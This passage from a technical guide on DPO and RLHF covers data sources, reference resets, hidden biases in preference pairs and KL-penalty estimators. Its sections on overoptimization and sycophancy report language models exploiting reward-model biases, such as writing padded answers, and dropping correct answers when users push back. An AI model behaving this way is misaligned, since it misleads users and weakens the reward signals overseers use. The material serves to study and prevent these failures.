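With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, these come to 100,000 and about 3,900, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors. The result assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the labeller reproduces the true preferences exactly, and that the target has the form above. Each batch must also be larger than a threshold proportional to C, or the theorem doesn't guarantee that the next round will be better.

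The guarantee is too loose to set a batch size in practice. Even with β · R = 1, it multiplies the required size by about 2,800, before further factors for the number of features. But it does suggest how to divide a labelling budget. Under a somewhat stronger assumption about C, large batches are most useful at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the estimate needs to be precise.

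Kim, Yun and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, using labels from a reward model. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4% over three rounds of on-policy DPO, while three passes of off-policy DPO reached 41.3%. On-policy DPO also scored higher on three other tests, including GSM8K (77.3 against 76.5), but by less than a point on each. Off-policy DPO scored higher on TruthfulQA (57.2 against 55.5) and on ARC, a science test (65.6 against 64.5). The shrinking gains on AlpacaEval 2 fit the theory, but three rounds are too few to confirm a particular rate of convergence.

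### When other models' responses work better

The theory mainly compares fresh samples with old samples from the SFT model. If fixed pairs come from another model, that model's coverage replaces C and may be much better than the SFT model's.

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested both sources over two rounds of DPO. The off-policy data was UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a variety of models. For the on-policy data, the current model answered the same prompts. PairRM, a preference model, labelled all the pairs. The table gives the data source for each round and the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

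| Starting model | Before | Other | Own | Other, other | Other, own | Own, other | Own, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT only) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

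Llama 3 always learned more from its own responses than from those of other models. Zephyr did best by far when trained first on other models' responses and then on its own. The three weakest models always did better with other models' responses, but by at most 2.4 points.

Sun and colleagues propose that training has two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model needs diverse responses because it rarely produces good ones. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it needs high-quality responses and can often supply them itself. To tell which stage a model is in, they use PairRM to compare its responses with the off-policy ones. If PairRM ranks the model's own response higher in more than half of the comparisons, the model is in the second stage.

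This test identified the more useful data source in 14 of the 15 cases in the table, which cover each model at the start and after each of the two kinds of first round. The exception was Zephyr after a round on its own responses. Its new responses won 58% of comparisons, but other models' responses improved it more. The test also failed badly in an experiment with SLiC-HF, a different preference loss. Llama 3's own responses won 66% of comparisons at the start of the second round, but training on them cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

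Sun and colleagues' evidence for diversity comes from training Zephyr on a third dataset, sampled from Llama 3, with better but less varied responses than UltraFeedback. After one round on this dataset, Zephyr reached only 13.5%, compared with 20.8% on UltraFeedback. When the first round used UltraFeedback, a second round on the Llama 3 dataset brought Zephyr to 29.3%, compared with 23.8%. Quality alone can't explain the first result. However, responses from several models probably also differ more in quality within each pair, and this wider gap could account for some of what they attribute to diversity.

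### Choosing a mixture and deciding when to resample

A developer can begin by computing each candidate response's log-probability per token under the SFT model and comparing it with the average for the model's own samples. If those samples average −0.5 nats per token and another model's responses average −1.3, the log-probability of a typical 200-token response from the other model is 160 nats lower than that of a typical sample of the same length.

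*P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses probability to filter preference pairs for a model that answers questions about images. It drops pairs in which either response has too high a perplexity (a measure of how improbable its tokens are) or the gap in log-probability between the responses falls outside a set range. The paper also argues that DPO's gradient vanishes when the reference policy gives the chosen response almost no probability, but the policy starts as a copy of the reference, so the implicit reward starts at zero and the pair initially gets the same weight as any other. The practical risk is that training makes a response unlike the model's own much more likely, but the model still never produces anything like it.

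Low probability alone isn't a reason to reject a response, because what makes it improbable may be exactly what the SFT model needs to learn. The next step is therefore to compare quality, as Sun and colleagues did. On 200 prompts, the developer could compare each of two responses from the model with each of two from the other source, which takes 800 judgements. Most of the first round's pairs should come from the other source if it clearly wins, or from the model itself if its own responses win.

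Between these cases, a mixture is the safer choice, and Pan and colleagues' results suggest that it can help even if only 10% of the pairs involve the model's own responses. In Kim, Yun and colleagues' theoretical analysis, two rounds are enough if half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed set chosen to cover all the features evenly. Choosing that set requires knowing the features of every possible response, so for a language model the result supports mixing in general rather than a particular way of mixing.

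After a round, the developer should sample from the new policy on held-out prompts. The developer should resample if the new responses contain faults that are missing from the pairs, if the old responses have become much less probable than new ones, or if the win rate has stopped rising while the training loss still falls. The old labels remain correct, but they may compare responses the model is no longer likely to give.

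New responses need new labels, and an existing reward model can supply them only if it still agrees with people. The developer can check this by having people label a few hundred of the new pairs. If agreement has dropped, the developer should collect more human labels and refit the reward model before the next round. The developer can also drop pairs whose scores are nearly tied. *Humanline* (2025) describes online DPO with a minimum score gap that removed about 18% of the pairs, so the developers used 22% more prompts to keep the amount of data the same.

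### Resetting the reference between rounds

Each new round normally starts from the last round's policy, but the reference can either remain the SFT model or move to that policy as well. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) gives the optimum after N rounds with a reset each time:

π_N ∝ π_0 · exp((r_1 + r_2 + … + r_N) / β)

where π_0 is the starting policy and r_t is the reward in round t. If the reward is the same in three rounds, the result is the optimum of a single run with β divided by three. At β = 0.1, a one-point advantage multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000 in one round and by 10 trillion in three. Kim, Yun and colleagues therefore advise against resetting, because with enough rounds the policy would give only the highest-scoring response to each prompt.

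The main argument for resetting the reference is that a distant one can hold the policy back in later rounds. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a comparison in which a moving reference outperformed a fixed one. In mathematics experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, answer length collapsed and reward fell during online DPO when the reference stayed fixed.

Resetting the reference can also preserve mistakes. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that if a policy trained on wrong labels becomes the reference, the next round starts from those errors. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), repeated rounds of DPO could amplify a personality trait when each round continued from the previous model, but not when each restarted from the initial one. The reference changed along with the starting model, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

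A developer who wants the same preferences in every round should usually keep the SFT model as the reference. For methods that train on reward scores, Kim, Yun and colleagues propose resetting the reference but subtracting the implicit reward that the policy has already learned. With REBEL, a method that resets the reference, their model's AlpacaEval 2 score peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. When they subtracted part of the implicit reward, the score was still rising in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%. Either way, the developer should measure drift from the original SFT model, because divergence from the reference returns to zero each time the reference is reset.

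### A two-round example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts like the one about the train, and another model that gives answers A and B equally often. The SFT model's answers win only 34% of comparisons with the other model's answers, so the developer uses pairs from the other model for round 1. After that round, the policy gives A 34% of the time, but it also gives D, the wrong answer, 32% of the time.

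The policy's answers now win 43% of comparisons, so the other model still does better on the quality test. But the other model's pairs never contain D, so adding more of them would not correct the mistake. The developer therefore samples two answers per prompt from the new policy, for a total of 2,000 responses and 1,000 judgements. About 430 of the pairs compare D with a different answer, and about 120 compare C with a different answer. In roughly 300, both answers are of the same kind, so the policy learns nothing from them.

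If the labels follow the true rewards and round 2 reaches its optimum at β = 1, the results are:

| | SFT model | After round 1 | Round 2, SFT model as reference | Round 2, reference reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 10% | 34% | 30% | 60% |
| B (padded) | 60% | 28% | 25% | 7% |
| C (best) | 5% | 6% | 41% | 30% |
| D (wrong) | 25% | 32% | 4% | 3% |
| Average true reward | −0.90 | −0.44 | 0.81 | 1.09 |
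| Drift from the SFT model (nats) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.42 |

Both choices nearly eliminate D. With the reset, however, A is still twice as common as C, as it was in the SFT model, because A's reward of 1 counted in both rounds and C's reward of 2 counted only in the second, making their totals equal. The reset also produces a higher average reward, but only because it allows more drift. Keeping the SFT model as the reference and lowering β to 0.765 in round 2 would give the same drift as the reset, 1.42 nats, with an average reward of 1.25, and C would make up 55% of the answers.

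## Checking preference pairs for signals nobody intended

The chosen and rejected responses will differ in ways the developer didn't plan, whichever models supply them. A preference loss favours any feature that is more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, including features nobody intended.

The differences between chosen and rejected responses can be too small for a reader to notice. Suppose exactly one response in each of 100,000 pairs contains an exclamation mark, and that response is the chosen one 51% of the time. Someone who reads 200 pairs would see a split of about 102 to 98, which looks like chance. Over the whole dataset the split is 51,000 to 49,000, more than six standard deviations from even, and the model may well learn to favor exclamation marks.

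### Length and formatting

Length is the easiest accidental difference to measure. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the length differences in the Olmo 3 data to AI judges, which tend to prefer longer responses, and to large models, which tend to write longer responses than small models. Before filtering, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the delta-learning pairs, where the larger model's response is always chosen. Human raters seem to have a weaker form of this bias. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for longer responses, and length alone could not separate chosen from rejected responses.

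The size of the bias depends heavily on which models write the responses. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, compared a judged dataset with pairs from two fixed models:

| Source of the chosen and rejected responses | Chosen response longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by an AI judge | 55% | 64 |
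| Qwen3 4B and 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | 81% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B and 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B and 1B | 48% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B and 1B | 44% | −8 |

The bias can also favor shorter responses. In the weak-model pairs that Geng and colleagues built, the chosen responses were generally shorter than the rejected ones. They suspect this is because the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

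Olmo 3 filtered the chat and multi-turn parts of its preference data by length, keeping only pairs whose responses differed by at most 100 tokens. It did not apply this limit to the other parts because longer answers help with reasoning tasks. Such a limit reduces the length differences, but length would still predict every label if the chosen response were 60 tokens longer in every remaining pair.

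The filter made the model's answers much shorter and lowered its mathematics scores after DPO. The developers accepted this because they almost always preferred the shorter answers in their informal reading. In the later reinforcement learning stage, the model tuned on filtered data trained more stably and ended up performing better than the one tuned on unfiltered data. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that a concise 7-billion-parameter model makes better use of the 8,000 tokens it is allowed to write during that stage.

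*BA-DPO* (2026) summarises earlier work in which reward models still gave higher scores to certain response formats after a correction for length. In that work, lists, markdown and emojis also biased training, much as length does.

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. A likely explanation is that dropping hedges reduces the penalty by shortening the answer, and reward models also tend to score confident answers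 higher.

This experiment changed the reward in RLHF, and filtering pairs for DPO may have different side effects. Length is also linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. Training for shorter answers could therefore favour sycophantic ones, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the length-penalty runs.

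### Bias from using only two generators

If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any habit that distinguishes the two models also predicts the label. Curci and colleagues calculate how well it does so. Let p_c be the share of the chosen model's answers that contain bold text, and p_r the share for the rejected model. A classifier that sees only the bold text picks the response that has it, and guesses when both or neither do. Its accuracy is

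p_c · (1 − p_r) + ½ · [p_c · p_r + (1 − p_c) · (1 − p_r)] = ½ + ½ · (p_c − p_r)

Suppose the rates are 0.8 and 0.3. In 56% of pairs, only the chosen response has bold text, and in 38%, both or neither do. The classifier gets all of the 56% right and half of the 38%, for an accuracy of 0.75. If the rejected model uses bold text more often, the classifier picks the response without it, and the formula uses the absolute difference between the rates.

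Three unrelated habits with these rates would together predict the label about 90% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the rates would stay the same. If the responses were otherwise alike, training on such pairs at β = 1 would multiply the odds of bold text by 9.3, according to the formula for the DPO optimum given earlier.

A dataset-wide average can hide an unintended signal. Suppose the model that wrote the chosen responses uses numbered steps in 90% of its mathematics answers and 10% of its coding answers, while the model that wrote the rejected responses does the reverse. If the two subjects are equally common, numbered steps predict the label no better than chance overall. Within each subject, their presence or absence predicts it 90% of the time, and a language model can easily tell mathematics from code, so it can learn both patterns.

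When the responses come from many models, the models' different habits can cancel out, because a model that often uses bold text will sometimes write the rejected response. A habit that the better models share, such as writing longer answers, won't cancel out.

Curci and colleagues tested the effect on training using a preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B, with responses from many models and labels from an AI judge. They kept the prompts and regenerated the responses with one pair of models at a time, always labeling the larger model's response as preferred. They also drew responses from a pool of models without using a judge. The table shows the average change over seven benchmarks after DPO, in percentage points.

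| Trained model | Many models, AI judge | One pair (average of five pairs) | Seven of the same models, pooled | Nine mostly different models, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 3.18 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.83 | 0.82 | 1.21 | 2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 2.64 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.06 |

Single pairs did worse than the judged data for every model, but limited generator diversity accounts for only part of the shortfall. Pooling the same models recovered about a tenth of it on average, and the nine-model pool recovered a little over a quarter. The nine-model pool also changed which models wrote the responses and used benchmark scores to decide which ones to prefer, so its gain isn't due to diversity alone. The AI judge probably accounts for some of the rest.

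There is good evidence that style can predict which response was labeled as chosen. On grade-school mathematics problems, Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on 11 formatting features, such as bold text, bullet points and the marker before the final answer. For an OLMo 2 pair with almost no length bias, the classifier ranked a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time. For a second pair, selected as an extreme case, it did so 100% of the time.

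It is less certain that style caused the poor benchmark results. During training, the models ranked single-pair data correctly far more often than the judged data, without a matching gain on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were exploiting style. But a wide gap in quality would also make pairs easy to rank, and the researchers did not retrain without the style features.

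These results also conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, whose cheap pairs from two Qwen models worked as well as a judged dataset for Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Curci and colleagues trained only models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, most of which were already released chat models. They also found that single-pair data needed lower learning rates to avoid damaging the model. A pair that worked for one model and set of hyperparameters may therefore not work for another.

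### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

Formatting is visible in the responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, by Camila Blank and four colleagues, investigates sycophantic agreement that Olmo 3 acquired from preference pairs in which a reader would not see it.

The researchers ask a model a factual multiple-choice question and then challenge its answer with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." They use 1,000 questions that every model in the study initially answers correctly, so any changed answer is wrong. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of answers that change.

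The rate for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model was 12% after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after the final reinforcement learning stage. Yet only 4% of its roughly 260,000 preference pairs are multi-turn conversations. Blank and colleagues found 11 of these in which the user corrected a fact, and none in which the chosen response wrongly gave way. An AI judge found that about 6% of the chosen responses agreed with a view the user had expressed, as did about 6% of the rejected ones. The labels also favoured responses that corrected a user's false claim, as an earlier section described.

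The researchers then retrained the SFT model on different versions of the data:

| Training after SFT | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on all pairs | 31.6% |
| DPO on judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO on delta-learning pairs only (Qwen3 32B chosen, 0.6B rejected) | 38.1% |
| DPO on the same delta-learning pairs with reversed labels | 0.6% |
| SFT on the chosen responses from all pairs | 21.3% |

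Reversing the labels keeps the prompts and responses the same, so the difference between 38.1% and 0.6% must come from the contrast between the responses. (The paper's main text gives 35% for the original labels, but its full results give 38.1%.) Reversal also did a lot of other damage, however. The model's accuracy on MMLU, the test that supplied the questions, fell from 56% to 39%, partly because many of its answers no longer contained a recognisable choice.

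SFT on the chosen responses produced less than half of the increase that DPO did. The Olmo model also became much more sycophantic than its teacher Qwen3 32B, which wrote many of those responses and changes its own answer only 13.6% of the time. Imitation can't easily explain this gap, but learning from the difference between the two teachers can, because DPO may exaggerate that difference, as it did with section headings in the experiment by Geng and colleagues.

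Changing the loss did not solve the problem. Six other preference losses, including some that use no reference policy, produced rates between 32% and 45%. The 45% figure is unreliable because that model gave no readable answer to almost half of the challenges.

Changing the generators had a much larger effect. Tülu-3-8B's rate fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO on its original data, which came from a pool of models and an AI judge. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but used Qwen3 32B for the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B for the rejected ones, the rate after DPO was 27.0%.

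All of these figures come from challenges in which the user didn't suggest another answer. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the Olmo model gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO. The experiments also cover only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one form of sycophancy.

### Predicting the transfer from the teachers

Blank and colleagues derive a predictor from the DPO loss. If model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is log [p_C(y) / p_R(y)], the log-ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to a response y. For answers that give way to a challenge, they approximate this reward by log(s_C / s_R), where s_C and s_R are the two models' rates of sycophantic agreement.

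For Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, the implied reward is log(13.6/0.6), or about 3.1, for giving way and log(86.4/99.4), or −0.14, for standing firm. It therefore strongly favours giving way, even though both teachers usually stand firm.

To test the predictor, the researchers trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 models. The log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. It is also more informative than the plain difference. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B differ by 20.7 points and the two Qwen models by only 13.0, but the Llama pair's log-ratio is only 0.6. Training with the larger Llama model's responses as chosen gave a rate of 22.2%, compared with 38.1% for the Qwen pair.

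However, much of the correlation depends on one teacher, Qwen3 0.6B, which almost never gives way and so produces all the extreme log-ratios. Among the ten pairs without it, the published rates give an R² of only about 0.2. For example, Qwen3 32B over 14B has a log-ratio of 0.9 and produced a rate of 15.8%, while Qwen3 14B over 4B has a slightly negative log-ratio and produced 24.5%. The predictor is useful for spotting a very lopsided pair but can't rank similar ones.

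The theory also has a gap. The formula describes what happens on prompts like those in the data, and the data contains almost no conversations in which a user disputes a correct answer. Something in the teachers' ordinary answers must be associated with how they respond to a challenge, but nobody has identified it.

### Why filtering failed

If a small number of pairs had caused the sycophancy, removing them would have prevented it. Blank and colleagues tried two ways of finding such pairs.

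One method used the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers measured how the activations on the test questions changed from the SFT model to the DPO model. For each training pair, they also measured the difference in the SFT model's activations between the chosen and rejected responses. They then removed the pairs whose difference was closest in direction to that change. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs this way had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. Here, removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy.

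The other method used a system prompt that tells the model to yield to social pressure. The researchers scored each pair by how much more this prompt raised the probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. The method didn't work with the settings used for Olmo 3. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made the model no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random pairs, and removing the high-scoring pairs didn't help either. The method did work on an older mixture of preference datasets.

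The amount of data mattered more than which pairs it contained:

| Random delta-learning pairs used for DPO | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

This pattern suggests that a large share of the pairs each contribute a little. About 75,000 pairs are enough to match the sycophancy of the released DPO model, so a developer could discard over 70% of the dataset and still get an equally sycophantic model. Filtering remains useful for faults concentrated in certain pairs, such as a rejected response that repeats itself. To remove a trait that runs through all of one model's writing, the developer has to change the models or how they are paired.

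### Auditing the pairs

The easiest check is to train a classifier to predict the preferred response from style alone. The developer records features such as length, lists, bold text, headings, opening phrases and hedges for each response, then gives the classifier the features of both responses, with the two responses in random order. The classifier should be trained on some prompts and tested on others, with a separate score for each subject. On 2,000 test pairs, the standard error is about one percentage point, so an accuracy of 55%, compared with 50% by chance, already indicates that style predicts the preference.

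A high score doesn't always mean the data is faulty. *UNMASK* (2026) applied an automated search for surface shortcuts to RewardBench 2, a set of human preferences for testing reward models. Apologetic refusals strongly predicted the label on safety questions, where a refusal is often the right answer. But on mathematics questions, an instructional opening predicted the label better than correctness did. To separate the two cases, the developer can ask careful raters to find pairs of equally good responses, then check which features the original labels still favour.

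Such pairs can also help repair the dataset. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes adding pairs of equally good responses that differ in an unwanted feature and training on them as ties. It selects the ties that should most reduce the model's reliance on that feature, and cites work by Moya and colleagues in which training on ties reduced such reliance in DPO overall.

A low score doesn't rule out an unintended signal, because the classifier can only use the features it receives. *UNMASK* tested 95 candidate features on one part of RewardBench 2 and found nothing significant, which could mean that there was no surface signal or that the features couldn't capture it. A style-only classifier would also miss a trait like Olmo 3's sycophancy if the trait has no visible sign in the pairs.

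To check for hidden traits, the developer should measure how often each model that generates responses gives way to pressure, states false claims confidently or refuses harmless requests. If several models write the chosen responses, the developer can average their rates, weighted by how many responses each one wrote, then do the same for the rejected responses and compare the two averages. Rare behaviours need large tests. At Qwen3 0.6B's rate of 0.6%, 200 challenges would produce about one changed answer, far too few for a reliable log-ratio. These tests also miss any trait the developer didn't think to measure.

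A developer can catch some unintended signals by training one copy of the SFT model on the original pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped, then comparing both with the starting model on a broad set of tests. If a behaviour becomes more common in one copy and less common in the other, the difference between the chosen and rejected responses probably caused the change. If it changes in the same direction in both, something else about the training is more likely the cause.

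The comparison can also reveal an effect that is hard to see in the normal run. Before DPO, the Olmo model gave in nearly 100% of the time when users named a wrong answer. Training on the delta-learning pairs barely changed that rate, but reversing the labels lowered it to 82%. However, the reversed model may become so much worse in general that its results are hard to interpret, and the run doesn't identify which feature of the responses is responsible. A small pilot may also miss the problem, since the Olmo model's sycophancy rose by less than two points with 10,000 pairs.

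If these checks find a problem, a reasonable next step is to use more varied generators. Pairing models with similar rates of the unwanted trait removes the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, and a larger pool makes it less likely that one model's habits will dominate. The developer should then repeat the classifier and trait tests, because if the judge favours strong models, the tuned model can still pick up any trait those models share. Training on Olmo 3's judged pairs, which came from 23 models, still raised sycophancy from 12.5% to 21.1%.

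Mixing in pairs from a larger pool may not be enough. Ettinger and colleagues report that development runs for Olmo 3 averaged 57.6 over nine benchmarks with delta-learning pairs alone, 57.4 with judged pairs alone, and 60.4 with both. But the released DPO model, which was trained on such a mixture, had a sycophancy rate of 32%.

A clean audit of the pairs doesn't prove that a correction has worked. Lamparth and colleagues construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and audit data, but different reference policies. The correction succeeds in one case and makes the trained model worse in another, although every score computed on the audit data is identical across the cases. To tell such cases apart, the developer has to train with and without the correction and compare the two models' own answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, stated confidence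 and sycophancy as well as quality.

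## Limiting drift in RLHF

RLHF penalizes the policy for drift because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Developers can set and calculate this penalty in several ways, and they can also limit drift by stopping training early.

### Why the scores become less reliable

Suppose labelers compared answers of 10 to 60 words about catching trains, and usually preferred the longer ones because those mentioned buying a ticket. A reward model can fit these labels by rewarding length. If the policy then starts writing 300-word answers, the reward model will score them highly even though no labeler judged an answer of that length. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give length as an example of this failure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, having seen policies in the InstructGPT setting write very long answers where people would have preferred short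 ones.

Ordinary noise in the scores does less harm. If the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, the share of any rise in score that reflects real quality is

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

If quality and the reward model's error have equal variances, a policy that gains two points of score gains one point of quality. This kind of error alone reduces the gain in quality but never makes quality fall. When quality falls while the score rises, there must be another cause, and Gao and colleagues mainly blame text unlike the reward model's training data.

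### One update

An RLHF update runs as follows, with invented numbers for one short answer and β = 0.1:

1. The policy generates several answers to a prompt. One of them has five tokens.
2. The reward model reads the finished answer and gives it a score of 1.8.
3. The reference policy computes the probability of the same five tokens. The log-ratios of policy to reference are 0.7, 0.1, −0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, which add up to 2.0 nats.
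4. The training program charges β times the log-ratio at each token and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, usually adds the score at the end. The whole answer earns 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6.
5. The program compares this with a baseline, such as the average for the other answers to the prompt. If that average is 1.3, the answer did better than expected, and the update makes its tokens more likely.

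A token can't affect the penalties that came before it, so the program can leave them out of that token's return. The fourth token's return, for example, is 1.8 − 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 1.66.

PPO and GRPO also clip the update. Once a token's probability has changed by a set proportion since the policy generated the answer, moving it further in the same direction doesn't improve the training objective. Clipping keeps the policy near the version that produced the current batch, but small changes can still add up over many batches and take it far from the SFT model.

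### A fixed β, a KL target or a hard stop

With a fixed β, the final drift depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose the reference gives each of two answers half the time, and their rewards differ by 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of 0.11 nats from the reference. If a newly fitted reward model ranks the answers the same way but doubles the gap, the divergence rises to 0.33 nats at the same β.

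A developer can instead choose a target for the KL divergence and let the program adjust β, raising it when the measured KL is above the target and lowering it when the KL is below. In the example, β would settle at 2 and the divergence would return to 0.11 nats. The drawback is that the policy drifts as far as the target even when the reward model scores all the answers nearly the same. A fixed β would allow little drift in that case, but the program lowers β until tiny differences in score produce the target divergence.

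A hard stop ends training, or selects an earlier checkpoint, when the KL divergence reaches a limit. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of updates. A run that reaches 2 nats after 100 updates would therefore reach about 8 after 200. If checkpoints are saved at regular intervals, KL rises by more from each one to the next.

These methods usually track the average divergence, which can hide a few extreme answers. An average of 5 nats could mean 5 nats for every answer, or 100 nats for one answer in 20 and none for the rest.

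### Estimating the divergence

The exact KL divergence is a sum over all possible answers, so training programs estimate it from the answers they have sampled. Three estimators are common. With r as the reference's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's, they are:

- K1 = −log r, the plain log-ratio
- K2 = ½ · (log r)²
- K3 = r − 1 − log r, which is never negative

Suppose the next token can only be "Leave" or "Great":

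| Sampled token | Policy | Reference | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Leave" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| "Great" | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | 0.144 | 0.161 | 0.144 |

The true divergence is 0.144 nats, so K1 and K3 are right on average and K2 is slightly too high. But a single K1 value is off by about 0.55, compared with about 0.05 for K3. K3 adds r − 1 to K1, which cancels much of the noise without changing the average, because r averages exactly 1 over the policy's samples.

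K3 becomes erratic when the policy samples a token to which it now assigns a very low probability but the reference does not. If the policy gives the token a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.5, K1 is −6.2 and K3 is 493.

### Putting the penalty in the reward or in the loss

An accurate estimate of the divergence can still push the policy in the wrong direction. The gradient of the KL divergence has two parts:

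∇KL = E[ log(π / π_ref) · ∇ log π ] + E[ ∇ log π ]

Here E is the average over the policy's samples. The first part comes from changing how often the policy samples each token, and the second from changing the log-ratio of the sampled tokens. The second part is zero because probabilities add up to one.

If the program subtracts K1 from the reward, as InstructGPT's PPO did, it treats the estimate as a fixed number and adjusts how often the policy picks the token. This gives the first part, which is the correct gradient. If the program adds K1 to the loss instead, automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as given and differentiates the estimate itself. This gives the second part, so the penalty adds noise and on average doesn't limit drift.

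*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that using K3 in the loss, as GRPO popularized, gives the gradient of a different divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is averaged over the reference's samples instead of the policy's. Using K2 in the loss gives the correct gradient for a single choice, even though its value is biased.

The two-token example shows how much this matters. The table gives the average gradient with respect to the policy's score for "Leave" when the reference probability is 0.25. A positive number pulls the policy back towards the reference. The last column gives results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), which trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems.

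| Penalty | Policy at 0.5 | Policy at 0.9 | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.27 | 0.30 | stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | 0.02 | −0.35 | partial or full collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.25 | 0.65 | stable |

The negative number means that including K3 in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference. When the policy chooses "Leave" 90% of the time, K3 is 0.56 for "Leave" and 4.49 for "Great". The policy would move back toward the reference by choosing "Great" more often, but the larger penalty teaches it to avoid "Great" even more. This may well explain the collapses.

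The two K3 rows add up to the K1-in-reward row, so using K3 in both places restores the correct gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) does this for each token by multiplying K3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability when sampled, then differentiating the product. It reports that the original K3 gave huge weights to tokens that the policy had made unlikely, which degraded the policy's samples and destabilised training. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes another fix that reports K3's value but uses K2's gradient.

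A loss calculated token by token can miss part of the drift, even if the gradient for each token is correct. Opening with "Great" makes a padded answer more likely, but the opening token's gradient doesn't include the drift that comes later. Subtracting a drift penalty from the reward fixes this, because each token's update then takes into account the penalties on the tokens that follow.

Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss on every test. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% in mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training subject for Qwen2.5-7B, and 16% and 4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They attribute this to the unbiased gradient. However, the same β can restrain the policy by different amounts under the two penalties, as the last column of gradients shows, and lower values of β gave better results with both. K1 may have done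 better partly because it restrained the policy less. The rewards also came from checking answers, so these results don't show which penalty better protects a policy from a faulty reward model.

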